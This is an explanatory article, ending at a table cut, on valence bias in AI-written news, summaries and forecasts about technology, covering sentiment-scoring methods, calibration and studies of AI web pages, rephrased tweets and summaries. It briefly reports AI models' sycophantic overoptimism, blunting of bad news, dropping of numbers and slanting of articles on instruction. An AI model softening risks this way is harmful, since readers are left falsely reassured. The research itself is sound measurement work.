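# Valence bias in AI-generated news and forecasts about technology

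## What valence bias is and how it can be told from other errors

Valence bias is a systematic error that makes things seem better or worse than they are. Valence means whether a statement or an outcome is good or bad for the people concerned. For example, a house fire has negative valence for the family that lives there, and a cure has positive valence for the patients. A lean counts as bias only if someone measures it against a stated baseline and finds that the errors consistently go in the same direction. Psychologists have looked for such errors in human judgement for decades. The same question now applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they write and summarise news and estimate the probability of future events. If their errors make things seem better than they are, readers will be too reassured, and few readers know enough about new technologies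 to notice.

An invented news item shows where such a lean could enter.

> A start-up has started selling a home battery that charges in twenty minutes. During a trial in 400 homes, six units overheated and one caught fire. The fire service warns owners not to install the battery in a bedroom or hallway. An independent engineer puts the chance of a recall within a year at 30%.

Suppose one AI system rewrites this item so that six units "ran warmer than intended", one had "a thermal event", and the warning becomes "guidance on placement". Every fact survives in some form, including the 30%, but the *tone* has changed, which is how positive or negative the wording is. Another system keeps "overheated" and "caught fire" but leaves out the fire service. This changes the *selection*, which is the choice of facts to include. A third system repeats the item word for word, but when a reader asks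 for its own estimate of the chance of a recall, it answers 10%. If the engineer's 30% is the better figure, that answer has a *probability bias* towards reassurance.

Each of these can occur without the others. A program that scores tone by adding up words' emotional values gives "a 30% chance of a recall" and "a 10% chance of a recall" the same score, because the numerals have no emotional value. Leaving out facts can even darken the tone. For example, an article that drops the sentence about fast charging mentions only the fires. A writer can also describe a danger in lurid words and then call it very unlikely. Evidence that AI articles sound cheerful is therefore not evidence about the probabilities that the same models would give.

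### Positive compared with what?

The obvious baseline for a summary or rewrite is its source text. An article that a model writes from scratch has no source, so researchers compare it with a human counterpart, such as a journalist's report of the same event. The baseline for a probability is what happened. A single outcome is weak evidence of bias, since a year without a recall is compatible with both a 10% and a 30% chance of one. Detecting a bias therefore takes many forecasts.

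Calling a text "too positive" is meaningful only relative to one of these baselines, because the same text can be too positive by one and too negative by another. *Mediatization and the Disproportionate Attention to Negative News*, a study of media coverage of aviation incidents from 1991 to 2015, found that the number of incidents fell while relative media attention to them rose. An AI summary that faithfully reproduced this coverage would still mislead readers about the safety of flying. A less negative summary would look biased compared with the source but might be closer to the incident record.

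Human-written text has leanings of its own. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) took the most common words from 24 collections of text in ten languages and paid native speakers to rate about 100,000 of them from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive), with fifty ratings per word. In all 24 collections, the median word was rated above the neutral 5. This result describes vocabulary, and Dodds and colleagues state that it does not make every text positive.

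By contrast, *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* (Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt, 2022) used sentiment software to analyse 23 million headlines from 47 popular American news outlets and found that they grew more negative between 2000 and 2019. Outlets have a commercial reason to write negative headlines. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 randomised trials in which the website Upworthy had tested different headlines for the same story. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Positive words were still slightly more common than negative ones in those headlines (2.83% of all words against 2.62%), which fits the vocabulary ratings.

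A fair comparison with human writing also has to match the topic. In *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025), all three sentiment models rated most news articles about science as positive. An AI article about a new battery may therefore sound much more positive than the average front page but no more positive than ordinary science reporting.

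People also seem to overrate their own prospects. In Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), 258 college students compared their chances of experiencing 42 events with the chances of their classmates. On average they rated themselves above the norm for good events and below it for bad ones. The finding became one of the best known in psychology, but the method behind it has a flaw. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, explain it with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get. Imagine that everyone knows their own future and answers on the usual scale, from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). The 6% circle +3 and the other 94%, cautiously, −1. The average is

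0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76,

which a researcher would read as optimism although nobody has made a mistake. In five studies that controlled for this and related artefacts, Harris and colleagues found no optimism left over. Their criticism applies to this comparative method and leaves other evidence of human optimism standing, but it does make "no more optimistic than people are" a shaky yardstick for a machine.

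### Errors that resemble valence bias

A model can understate a danger for reasons unrelated to whether the outcome is good or bad. *Yes-bias*, or acquiescence, is a tendency to affirm whatever the question asks about. A preference for the status quo lowers the probability a model gives to any change, welcome or unwelcome. Overconfidence pushes probabilities too far towards 0% or 100%. The invented figures below show how each error would change forecasts about the battery if the top row were correct.

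| | Recall (bad) | No recall (good) | Design prize (good) | New brand name (neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Positive valence bias | 20% | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Yes-bias | 40% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Preference for the status quo | 20% | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Overconfidence | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Valence bias, overconfidence and a preference for the status quo all produce the same 20% probability for the recall, so a researcher who asks only about harms cannot tell them apart. The design prize separates valence bias from the other two, because valence bias raises the prize's probability while the others lower it. To separate overconfidence from a preference for the status quo, researchers can ask about a change that is likely to happen, such as the new brand name. Overconfidence raises the probability of such a change, while a preference for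 the status quo lowers it. Researchers can separate yes-bias from valence bias by asking a model about both "recall" and "no recall". These are a *complementary pair*, two questions about one event, and their probabilities should sum to 100%. With yes-bias, the answers are 40% and 80%, which sum to 120%.

In a pilot run of *OptimismBench* (2026), a test of probability judgements by language models, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini gave good outcomes a mean probability of about 57.3% and bad outcomes about 55.8%. A forecaster with no information should average 50%. The benchmark's measure of optimism, Skew, adds the two excesses together, giving this model +13.1. The accompanying analysis attributes this score to inflated probabilities for both kinds of outcome, not to a lean towards good ones. Anthropic's model Sonnet erred differently, putting good outcomes 6.6 points below 50% and bad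 ones only 1.1 points below, so it underrated opportunities without overrating risks.

Imprecision alone can look like pessimism. As Harris and colleagues point out, a probability cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so noisy estimates drift on average towards the middle of the scale. The estimates are then too high for rare events and too low for common ones. The same error can therefore look like alarmism about a rare industrial accident or hype about a rare breakthrough.

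The word "optimist" also causes confusion in writing about technology. People often call someone an optimist for expecting a battery's capacity to double within two years. That forecast is about the speed of technical progress, not whether owners will be better off, and the same person could also expect more house fires without contradiction. A forecast of fast progress has no valence until somebody states who gains or loses by it. A model that overestimates the pace of a technology might therefore make its readers either hopeful or afraid.

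### How software scores tone

Nobody can read millions of headlines, so researchers who study tone usually leave the scoring to software. A much-used program is VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, designed for social media. Ten people rated each of some 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 to +4, and about 7,500 went into the final list. "Okay" has the value 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Five rules then adjust the values for exclamation marks, capital letters, words of degree such as "extremely", negation, and the word "but". According to the *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, the program adds up the adjusted values and squeezes the sum *s* into the range from −1 to +1:

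score = *s* / √(*s*² + 15)

"Good" on its own scores 0.44. In "The food here is great, but the service is horrible", one of Hutto and Gilbert's examples, the rule for "but" halves the value of "great" from 3.1 to 1.55 and multiplies the value of "horrible" by 1.5, from −2.5 to −3.75. The sum is −2.2, which gives the sentence a score of −0.49.

When this score is used to compare people and machines, both the cut-off and the length of the text matter. Hutto and Gilbert count a text as positive from 0.05 upwards, whereas vaderSentiment's documentation page *About the Scoring* sets the cut-off at 0.5. A sentence whose only emotional word is "good" is therefore positive under the first cut-off but neutral under the second. Chatbots tend to write at length, and length alone can change the score. A text with a sum of 2 scores 0.46, but repeating the same text doubles the sum to 4 and raises the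 score to 0.72, even though the tone is no more positive.

Human text can have a positive average score, so zero is not a natural baseline either. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) gives average VADER sentiment scores per sentence for human and machine text. The human sentences averaged 0.135. Google's Gemma (0.146) and Meta's Llama (0.160) were close to that, and only OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.260) was well above it.

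*Comparing Human and Machine Generated Text for Sentiment* (Ha and O’Donoghue, 2024) shows how much the choice of program matters. It scored human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions with VADER and with TextBlob, another program whose scores run from −1 to +1. Each cell below gives the human average first.

| Questions about | Words per answer | VADER | TextBlob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 82 / 196 | 0.34 / 0.08 | 0.14 / 0.12 |
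| Finance | 176 / 233 | 0.46 / 0.74 | 0.10 / 0.12 |
| Open topics | 31 / 356 | 0.11 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.09 |
| Computer science | 193 / 183 | 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.05 / 0.07 |

VADER scores ChatGPT's financial answers as much more positive than the human ones, but TextBlob scores them almost the same. Ha and O'Donoghue report low agreement between the two programs but give no coefficient. With both programs, ChatGPT's average is lower than the human average for medicine and higher for every other collection. Length could account for the whole VADER gap on open topics, where ChatGPT wrote more than eleven times as much, but not for the gap of 0.18 in computer science, where the answers were about equally long. The significance tests deserve little weight because the same test statistic, −6.9308, appears for three different collections, probably through a copying error.

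On tweets, VADER's scores correlated with the average judgement of twenty people about as well as one person's did (0.881 against 0.888), but news is a different kind of text. Newer programs use neural networks that take context into account. Rozado and colleagues tested theirs on 1,120 headlines and found it was right 75% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 80% of the time. With errors of that size, a single headline's score means little, but an average over millions of headlines can still show a trend.

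The sentiment level of a machine text scored by one program cannot be compared with that of a human text scored by another, because two programs can agree on trends and still differ on levels. Muteba Mwamba and Mago (2026), in *Monitoring Canada's Health Care Polycrisis Through News Headline Analysis*, scored the same Canadian headlines with VADER, which uses a word list, and with a neural network. The monthly averages rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.81), but the network scored lower in 57 of 58 months, even though it was trained on VADER's labels. *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026) likewise describes word lists and neural networks as giving "related but distinct signals", and *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) cites evidence that the networks' scores shift with the length and formality of a text.

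Language models used to judge tone can mistake neutral text for positive or negative. *To Labor is Not to Suffer* (Chen, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on texts that human annotators had marked as neutral. The models labelled between 62.5% and 90.2% of them positive or negative in one set of 7,323 posts, and between 71.6% and 91.3% in another set of 12,748. Smaller networks trained specifically on each set mislabelled 27.3% and 21.0%. One model labelled surprise that tomorrow would be Monday as negative, giving the reason that Monday begins the working week. The errors were mostly towards positive in the first set and towards negative in the second, so a fixed correction would not remove them. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do better, but many published comparisons of human and AI text relied on models of that generation or on simpler tools. *From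 Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) reports a milder fault in a newer system. In its first version, Google's Gemma 4 gave news articles labels that contradicted its own scores in 8.53% of cases.

*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, found that AI text is consistently more neutral than human text, but that results conflict on whether it is more positive or more negative. A model that moves everything towards neutral, an effect known as blunting, will make grim news look brighter even if it has no bias towards good news.

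### Post-training, calibration and the Brier score

A language model begins as a *base model*, a network trained to predict the next word in a large amount of text. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant, or *chat model*, by training it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. The base model can pick up leanings from the human writing it is trained on. Post-training can add another if raters favour pleasant answers, and researchers test for this by comparing a chat model with its base model.

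The standard check on probability forecasts is *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. The *Brier score* measures the error of individual forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

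If makers later recall three of ten new batteries, a forecaster who gave each battery a 30% chance of recall has a Brier score of (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21. A forecaster who understated the risk at 10% each time scores (3 × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.25, and one who overstated it at 50% also scores 0.25, because squaring removes the sign of the error. The *signed error*, forecast minus outcome, distinguishes the two, averaging −20 percentage points for the 10% forecasts and +20 for the 50% forecasts.

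## News and web pages written by AI

Web pages written with AI are much more cheerful on average than other web pages. The main evidence comes from *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Imperial College London, Stanford University and the Internet Archive. It is less certain that the models cause the difference, because people use AI far more for some kinds of page than for others. When models imitate news outlets, their articles are only slightly more positive than those of journalists.

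### The Internet Archive study

The researchers took 33 monthly samples of web pages dated between August 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and May 2025. They used the oldest stored copy of each page, extracted its longest paragraph, and kept the page only if that paragraph was in English and had at least 100 words.

The study identified AI text with Pangram v3, a commercial program that classifies text as AI-generated, AI-assisted or human-written. Pangram was the most consistent of the four detectors tested and made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words. However, the tests used only 20 AI texts and 20 human ones for each range of lengths, so they could have missed an error rate of a few per cent. Pangram classified about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

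Dolezal and colleagues measured tone by running the first 500 characters of each page through a neural network trained on tweets, which labels text as negative, neutral or positive. The AI pages had an average positive score of 0.7042 and the other pages 0.3400. The paper does not make clear whether these figures are shares of pages labelled positive or averages of the network's probability for that label, but the AI figure is about twice as high either way. Five hundred characters is roughly 80 words, which on many sites covers little more than the welcome text, so a warning further down would not affect the score.

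The study also found that months with more AI text tended to have more positive pages, with a correlation of 0.56 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Dolezal and colleagues attribute this to the "sycophantic and overoptimistic nature" of language models. In a survey of 303 American adults, 72% agreed that online writing feels increasingly "sanitized and artificially cheerful" as AI content spreads.

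### Other explanations for the cheerful tone

AI-written pages could be more positive than human-written ones simply because more of them advertise something. Suppose there are 100 pages. Half are promotional and score 0.8 for positivity, and the other half score 0.2, regardless of who writes them. The table shows what happens if people use AI mainly for the promotional pages.

| | Promotional pages | Other pages | Average score |
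|---|---|---|---|
| Written with AI | 30 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Written without AI | 20 | 45 | 0.38 |

These averages are close to the real ones, although AI has not made any page in the example more cheerful.

AI text seems to be most common where one would expect promotion. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that 29.5% of pages on .com addresses contained AI text in August 2026, compared with 6.1% on .edu addresses, used mainly by American universities, and 5.8% on .gov addresses, used by American government bodies. The share was also higher on the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them (27.5%) than on those with the most (11.6%). The two groups of sites with the fewest such links account for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text since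 December 2021. These groups include businesses with reason to describe themselves favourably, such as a dog-walking service, a hair salon, a roofing contractor and a pizza restaurant.

Visokay and colleagues found that adjusting for language, length and links narrowed the gap between .com and .gov only from 23.6 to 18.9 percentage points. Their results make the promotional explanation plausible but don't prove it, because the researchers did not sort pages by purpose or score their tone.

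A detector that mistook promotional human writing for AI would also create a gap in tone, but this is probably a minor problem. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a related detector, Open Pangram, on pages from before ChatGPT. It flagged 1.09% of .com pages and 0.41% of .gov pages from early 2021. False alarms were more common on commercial sites but far too rare to account for a 35% share.

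That 35% refers to new pages. Estimates for all pages are lower and vary widely. Visokay and colleagues estimated that AI wrote about 24% of the whole web and 32.8% of English-language pages in August 2026, while Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, but Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English and corrected for the errors of both, so the result depends heavily on the method. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found AI text on more than a third, which agrees with the Internet Archive study. However, the Pew Research Center, which published their analysis, notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and that these are not a random subset of the web.

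The correlation over time partly weakens the objection about promotional pages. In the example above, AI writes pages that people would have made just as positive, so the average for all 100 pages stays at 0.5. On the real web, positive pages became more common as AI text spread, which replacement alone would not explain. But AI also makes promotional pages cheaper to produce, and more of them would raise the average even if each was no more positive than a human-written one.

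The correlation is weak evidence because two series that both rise over the same period will correlate whatever the cause. Only about four of the monthly samples predate ChatGPT, too few to show whether pages were already becoming more positive. Such a trend would also widen the gap between 0.7042 and 0.3400, since most AI pages come from the later months. Correlating month-to-month changes instead of levels would be a stricter test, and comparing pages from the same site before and after it adopted AI would be better still. In the study's favour, two other features of the pages, the density of links (a correlation of −0.12) and the repetitiveness of the text (−0.02), showed no significant relationship with the AI share.

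### Factual errors

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether factual errors became more common as AI text spread, and found no statistically significant relationship (correlation −0.19). GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people each checked the claims from five pages. That makes at most 250 pages over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month, so the study could easily have missed a modest change in accuracy.

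The check also leaves out most of what matters for valence bias. The researchers told the model to skip opinions, predictions and vague statements, so a sentence such as "a recall is unlikely" would not reach a human checker. Omissions do not count as errors either, so an article about the home battery in the invented example could fail to mention the fire and still get a perfect score.

### News articles

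AI-written text is less common in newspapers than on new web pages in general. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) classed 9.1% of recent articles as wholly or partly AI-written. That audit covered 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers in the summer of 2025, according to Visokay and colleagues, and most of the AI use was in small local outlets. It also compares older articles by individual reporters with newer ones that a detector flagged. One of the newer articles describes a state agency as "poised to lead the charge", while the same reporter's older article names specific people and times.

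*AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) measured differences in sentiment between AI and human news on a larger scale. Three models (GPT-4o, Llama and DeepSeek-V3.2) wrote articles in the style of particular news outlets. On average, their articles were 0.07 to 0.18 standard deviations more positive than the journalists' articles. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI article would be more positive than a randomly chosen human one about 52% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

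The gap on the web is much larger. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.34 have a standard deviation of at most √(0.34 × 0.66) = 0.47, so a gap of 0.36 is at least 0.76 standard deviations, more than four times the largest difference in the news articles. Scores from separate studies are not strictly comparable, and the instruction to imitate an outlet may have reduced the models' usual tone. Still, if much of the difference on the web comes from the type of page, we would expect a much smaller gap in news articles.

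The AI articles differed from the journalists' articles more in content than in tone. They contained fewer names (by 0.33 to 0.49 standard deviations) and fewer numbers (by 0.43 to 0.46). DeepSeek's articles had fewer of both even though they were longer than the journalists'. For a reader trying to judge a risk, the missing numbers probably matter more than a slightly warmer tone. If "six of 400 units overheated" becomes "some units overheated", the reader can't tell whether the problem is rare or common. Vague wording can make a risk seem smaller or larger, so this loss has no fixed valence.

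AI-generated text can be more or less emotional than human writing, depending on the kind of text. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* describes one study in which AI news articles contained less fear and anger than human ones, and another in which AI hotel reviews were more emotional than human ones. The lower levels of fear and anger in news could reflect a bias towards good news or a general weakening of emotion. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether the AI articles also contained less positive emotion.

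In *Bias of AI-Generated Content*, an early study of AI news, Fang, Che and colleagues (2023) had seven models write new articles from the headlines of 8,629 New York Times and Reuters articles. They measured sentiment towards women and racial groups, not overall tone. In 39.5% of ChatGPT's articles about women, the relevant sentences were more negative than in the original, and Fang and colleagues class these articles as prejudiced. However, random differences alone would make about half the articles more negative, roughly the figure for the older model GPT-2 (51.3%). Fang and colleagues also report that sentiment in ChatGPT's "prejudiced" articles was 0.13 lower than in the originals, but they had selected only articles in which sentiment fell, so the difference had to be negative.

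No study appears to have directly compared the valence of AI-written and human-written technology news. Charles Darwin University's *Is this AI or a journalist?* describes a study of 150 newspaper articles, some about technology, and 150 matching articles by Google's Gemini, but the study looked for differences in linguistic style. In *Algorithmic Bias or Algorithmic Reconstruction?*, Nah, Luo and colleagues did compare tone, but they used GPT-2 and news about abortion and immigration.

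The human articles in such a comparison might be fairly upbeat too. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) classed 66% of articles about generative AI as neutral and 28% as positive, which leaves about 6% negative. Local and specialised American outlets were more positive than national ones, perhaps because they rely more on press releases.

### Answers about climate change and health

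People also learn about risks by asking chatbots. For *Cognitive networks identify AI biases on societal issues in Large Language Models* (2026), De Duro, Franchino and colleagues collected 33,000 answers in English and Italian about climate change, global warming and health misinformation. They report a "strong positivity bias" in all the models, which date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Each prompt asked the model what it thought about the topic, told it to answer according to its "inner beliefs", and asked for the longest possible reply.

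The finding rests mainly on counts of emotional words. A dictionary links about 11,000 English words to eight emotions, among them trust, anticipation, fear and sadness. For each emotion, software counts the matching words in an answer and compares the result with random sets of words from the same dictionary:

*z* = (count in the answer − average count in the random sets) / standard deviation of the random counts

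A *z* above 1.96 means the answer has unusually many words for that emotion, and a *z* below −1.96 means it has unusually few. If the random sets contain 20 sad words on average, with a standard deviation of 4, an answer with 10 sad words has a *z* of −2.5. Every model used unusually many trust words in at least 20% of its answers about climate change and global warming. Haiku and the English version of GPT-3.5 tended to avoid words of sadness, anger and disgust in more than half of their answers.

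Random words are a poor substitute for human writing, though, because the words people use most often lean positive, as Dodds and colleagues showed. A human essay on climate change might therefore get similar scores. De Duro and colleagues did not compare the answers with human texts, leaving that to future work.

"Positivity" also describes these emotions only loosely. Trust and anticipation were common but joy was not, and people can anticipate a disaster. De Duro and colleagues examined 100 of Llama 3's answers about climate change more closely. The words connected with "community" scored high for trust, even though they included "flood", "drought", "loss" and "disaster" alongside "protect" and "justice". An answer can evidently describe serious harm and still score as trusting. The study did not check how the answers described the likelihood or severity of any danger, so it cannot show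 that they understated the risks.

A second test found that positive words were connected to other positive words more often than chance would predict. The random baseline contained the same number of positive words as the real answers, so the number of positive words the models used does not explain this clustering.

Llama 3.1 used more words of trust and anticipation, and fewer of anger and disgust, than Llama 3. De Duro and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated fine-tuning, a part of post-training, might be responsible. But they acknowledge that size could explain some of the differences between models, and Llama 3.1 had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) while Llama 3 had 8 billion.

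### Instructions from the publisher

Whoever runs a model can choose its tone. Warp News, whose declared aim is "fact-based optimistic news", publishes technology stories by an AI writer called WALL-Y. WALL-Y's hopeful stories follow that policy, so they don't show how the underlying model would write for another publisher. An editor can also set the tone through the choice of subjects. One who assigns only stories about medical breakthroughs will publish hopeful articles even if the model adds no optimism. To isolate the model's contribution, a researcher could give it the same source several times, with neutral, optimistic and pessimistic instructions, and compare each article with the source.

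Fang and colleagues also tested gender bias by telling seven models to write as a journalist who believed in androcentrism, a male-centred view of the world. Only ChatGPT ever refused, but when it complied, its articles were significantly more biased than those of the other models. Training a model to follow instructions better may also make it better at slanting articles on request.

Readers rarely know about such instructions. American newspapers seldom disclose using AI at all, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*.

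### Upbeat text as training data

Developers train language models largely on web text, much of it from Common Crawl, so cheerful AI-written pages could make later models' writing more cheerful. Visokay and colleagues expect earlier models to shape the style of newer ones in this way, and Dolezal and colleagues warn that future models will learn from less varied text. Neither team tested whether the tone of later models changes.

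The size of any such effect depends on whether each new model adds some positivity of its own. As a rough illustration, suppose that human text has an average tone *h* and that AI text makes up a share *a* of the training data. Each new model reproduces the average tone of its training data, and post-training then adds an amount *b*. If *a* stays constant, the tone of successive models settles at

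*h* + *b* / (1 − *a*).

The feedback loop of models training on AI text would increase the bias from post-training by about a third if AI text made up 24% of the training data, and would double it at 50%. If post-training adds no bias, the models settle at the tone of human writing, however much AI text they learn from.

Real training is less simple, because developers filter web text and decide how much weight to give it. Dolezal and colleagues also expect post-training to avoid most of the effect, because it mainly uses newly generated data. If post-training largely determines how a chatbot sounds, the tone of the web may have little effect on the assistants people use. On the other hand, Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of AI text grew by 8.1 percentage points a year between January 2025 and August 2026, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

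## AI summaries and rewrites of existing text

Researchers can measure the change by comparing each summary or rewrite with its source, which avoids comparing two groups of pages that may differ for other reasons. The most common finding is blunting, a shift towards neutral in both good and bad news. There is less evidence that models favour positive wording, and the clearest case comes from a Chinese social network.

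### Rephrased tweets

In *Echoes of authenticity* (PNAS Nexus, 2025), Wang, Eshghi, Ding and Gopal measured how language models blunt the sentiment of text when rephrasing it. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*, the researchers had models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change and compared the sentiment scores before and after. Strongly positive and strongly negative tweets both became more neutral. The same happened with Amazon product reviews, with more advanced models, and even when the prompt told the model to preserve the original sentiment.

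In a 2023 version of the study, GPT-4 rephrased the tweets and VADER scored their sentiment. The scores of negative tweets seem to have shifted more than those of positive ones. In Warwick Business School's *How generative AI distorts human sentiment*, Eshghi calls the shift in negative text "more pronounced" and describes the overall result as a "shift towards positivity".

Negative text can shift more than positive text even if the model treats both the same way, because it may start further from zero. Suppose the negative tweets average −0.6 and the positive ones +0.3, and rephrasing keeps 60% of the sentiment in both. The negative tweets then rise by 0.24, while the positive ones fall by 0.12. To detect a lean, researchers have to compare the share of sentiment kept in each group.

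Some of the blunting may also come from scoring errors, since tweets with extreme scores include many that the software has misjudged. For example, a word list that counts "killer" as negative will score a tweet about "a killer deal on solar panels" too low. If the model rewrites this as "an excellent offer", the score jumps although the tone has hardly changed. Scoring human paraphrases of the same tweets would show how much of the effect comes from these errors. Length probably isn't the explanation, because VADER gives longer texts more extreme scores, so wordier rewrites would hide blunting.

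The change was large enough to affect research on public opinion. When Wang and colleagues repeated earlier studies of attitudes to climate change using the rephrased tweets, the results differed notably from those based on the originals. The researchers propose two remedies: a statistical model that estimates the original sentiment from the rephrased text, and further training that teaches a language model to preserve emotion. The statistical model can correct a researcher's averages but doesn't help someone who reads only the rephrased version.

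### The arithmetic of blunting

A simple formula separates blunting from valence bias:

rewrite = *k* × source + *c*

Here *k* is the share of the original sentiment that the rewrite keeps, and *c* is a constant shift towards positive sentiment (if *c* is above zero) or negative sentiment (if it is below). The table compares a model that only weakens sentiment (*k* = 0.6, *c* = 0) with one that also adds 0.05 to every score (*k* = 0.6, *c* = 0.05).

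| Source | Blunting only | Blunting and a positive lean |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (bad news) | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0 | +0.05 |
| +0.4 (good news) | +0.24 | +0.29 |

On bad news alone, both models would appear biased towards reassurance. Researchers can tell them apart using neutral texts, because blunting does not change the scores of those texts. With enough texts, they can estimate *k* and *c* together by fitting a straight line through the scores.

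Blunting can also change the average tone of a collection, and the direction depends on the sources. If 70 of 100 articles score −0.4 and the other 30 score +0.4, their average is −0.16. If a model's summaries keep 60% of each article's score, the average rises to −0.096, so the summaries look more optimistic than the articles. If 70 of the articles are positive instead, the average falls from +0.16 to +0.096, and the same model looks pessimistic.

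News about technology may be closer to the second case. In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, positive articles about generative AI far outnumbered negative ones. A model that only weakened both positive and negative sentiment would make such articles less enthusiastic on average. It would still tone down the few that report harm, and these may matter most to a reader who wants to know about risks.

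The effect compounds when a model rewrites text that a model has already rewritten. If each rewrite keeps 60% of the score, two rewrites change −0.4 to −0.144. This could happen if a news site used AI to rewrite a press report and a chatbot then summarised the result.

*CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, found a weaker change. When Meta's Llama 3.1 rewrote human-written texts to improve them, their average sentiment fell from 13.18% to 11.39% of the maximum positive score. About 46% of the texts lost more than a fifth of their original score, and 27% gained more than a fifth. Because the originals were mildly positive on average, either a shift toward neutral or a slight negative lean would produce this fall.

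The same study reports an average change of +628.55%, probably because of how it measured change rather than a huge shift towards positivity. It divided each change by the original score, so a text that went from 0.01 to 0.20 counts as a rise of 1,900%. A few originals close to zero can dominate such an average but hardly affect the median change, which was −14.59%.

An average shift toward neutrality can also hide an increase in negative emotions. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) examined how models replied to and continued Twitter and Reddit posts about climate change. The output was more neutral than the posts, especially in the replies, yet anger and fear increased in most cases. Both neutrality and these emotions can increase if others, such as joy, decrease. However, a reply doesn't have to match the tone of the original post, so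 this is weaker evidence of distortion than a change in a paraphrase would be.

### Summaries of interviews and product reviews

Summarising gives a model more freedom than paraphrasing, because the model has to leave things out. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models from five families summarise 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed between source and summary in 26.42% of cases, averaged over all the models and both collections.

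An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives 21.86%. The difference comes from two models that the team added later, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma-3-27B. In a reply to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues reported that the two models changed the label of 45.9% and 41.9% of the interviews and 27.8% and 26.5% of the reviews. Adding those figures to the eight earlier ones raises the average to 26.42%. Across all six models, the rate works out at 30.5% for interviews and 22.4% for reviews.

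These rates do not show whether the summaries became more positive or more negative, but the earlier version breaks the changes down by direction for the four original models. The table gives each kind of change as a percentage of all summaries. The last two columns also include the rare direct changes between negative and positive.

| Source and model | Negative to neutral | Neutral to negative | Positive to neutral | Neutral to positive | All upward | All downward |
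|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.2 | 8.6 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 14.2 | 10.6 |
| Interviews, Llama-3-8B | 8.9 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 11.6 | 10.3 |
| Interviews, Llama-3.2-3B | 9.9 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 10.1 |
| Interviews, Phi-3-mini | 13.1 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 16.4 | 9.8 |
| Reviews, GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.9 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Reviews, Llama-3-8B | 2.8 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
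| Reviews, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.7 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Reviews, Phi-3-mini | 6.9 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 1.6 | 10.7 | 23.8 |

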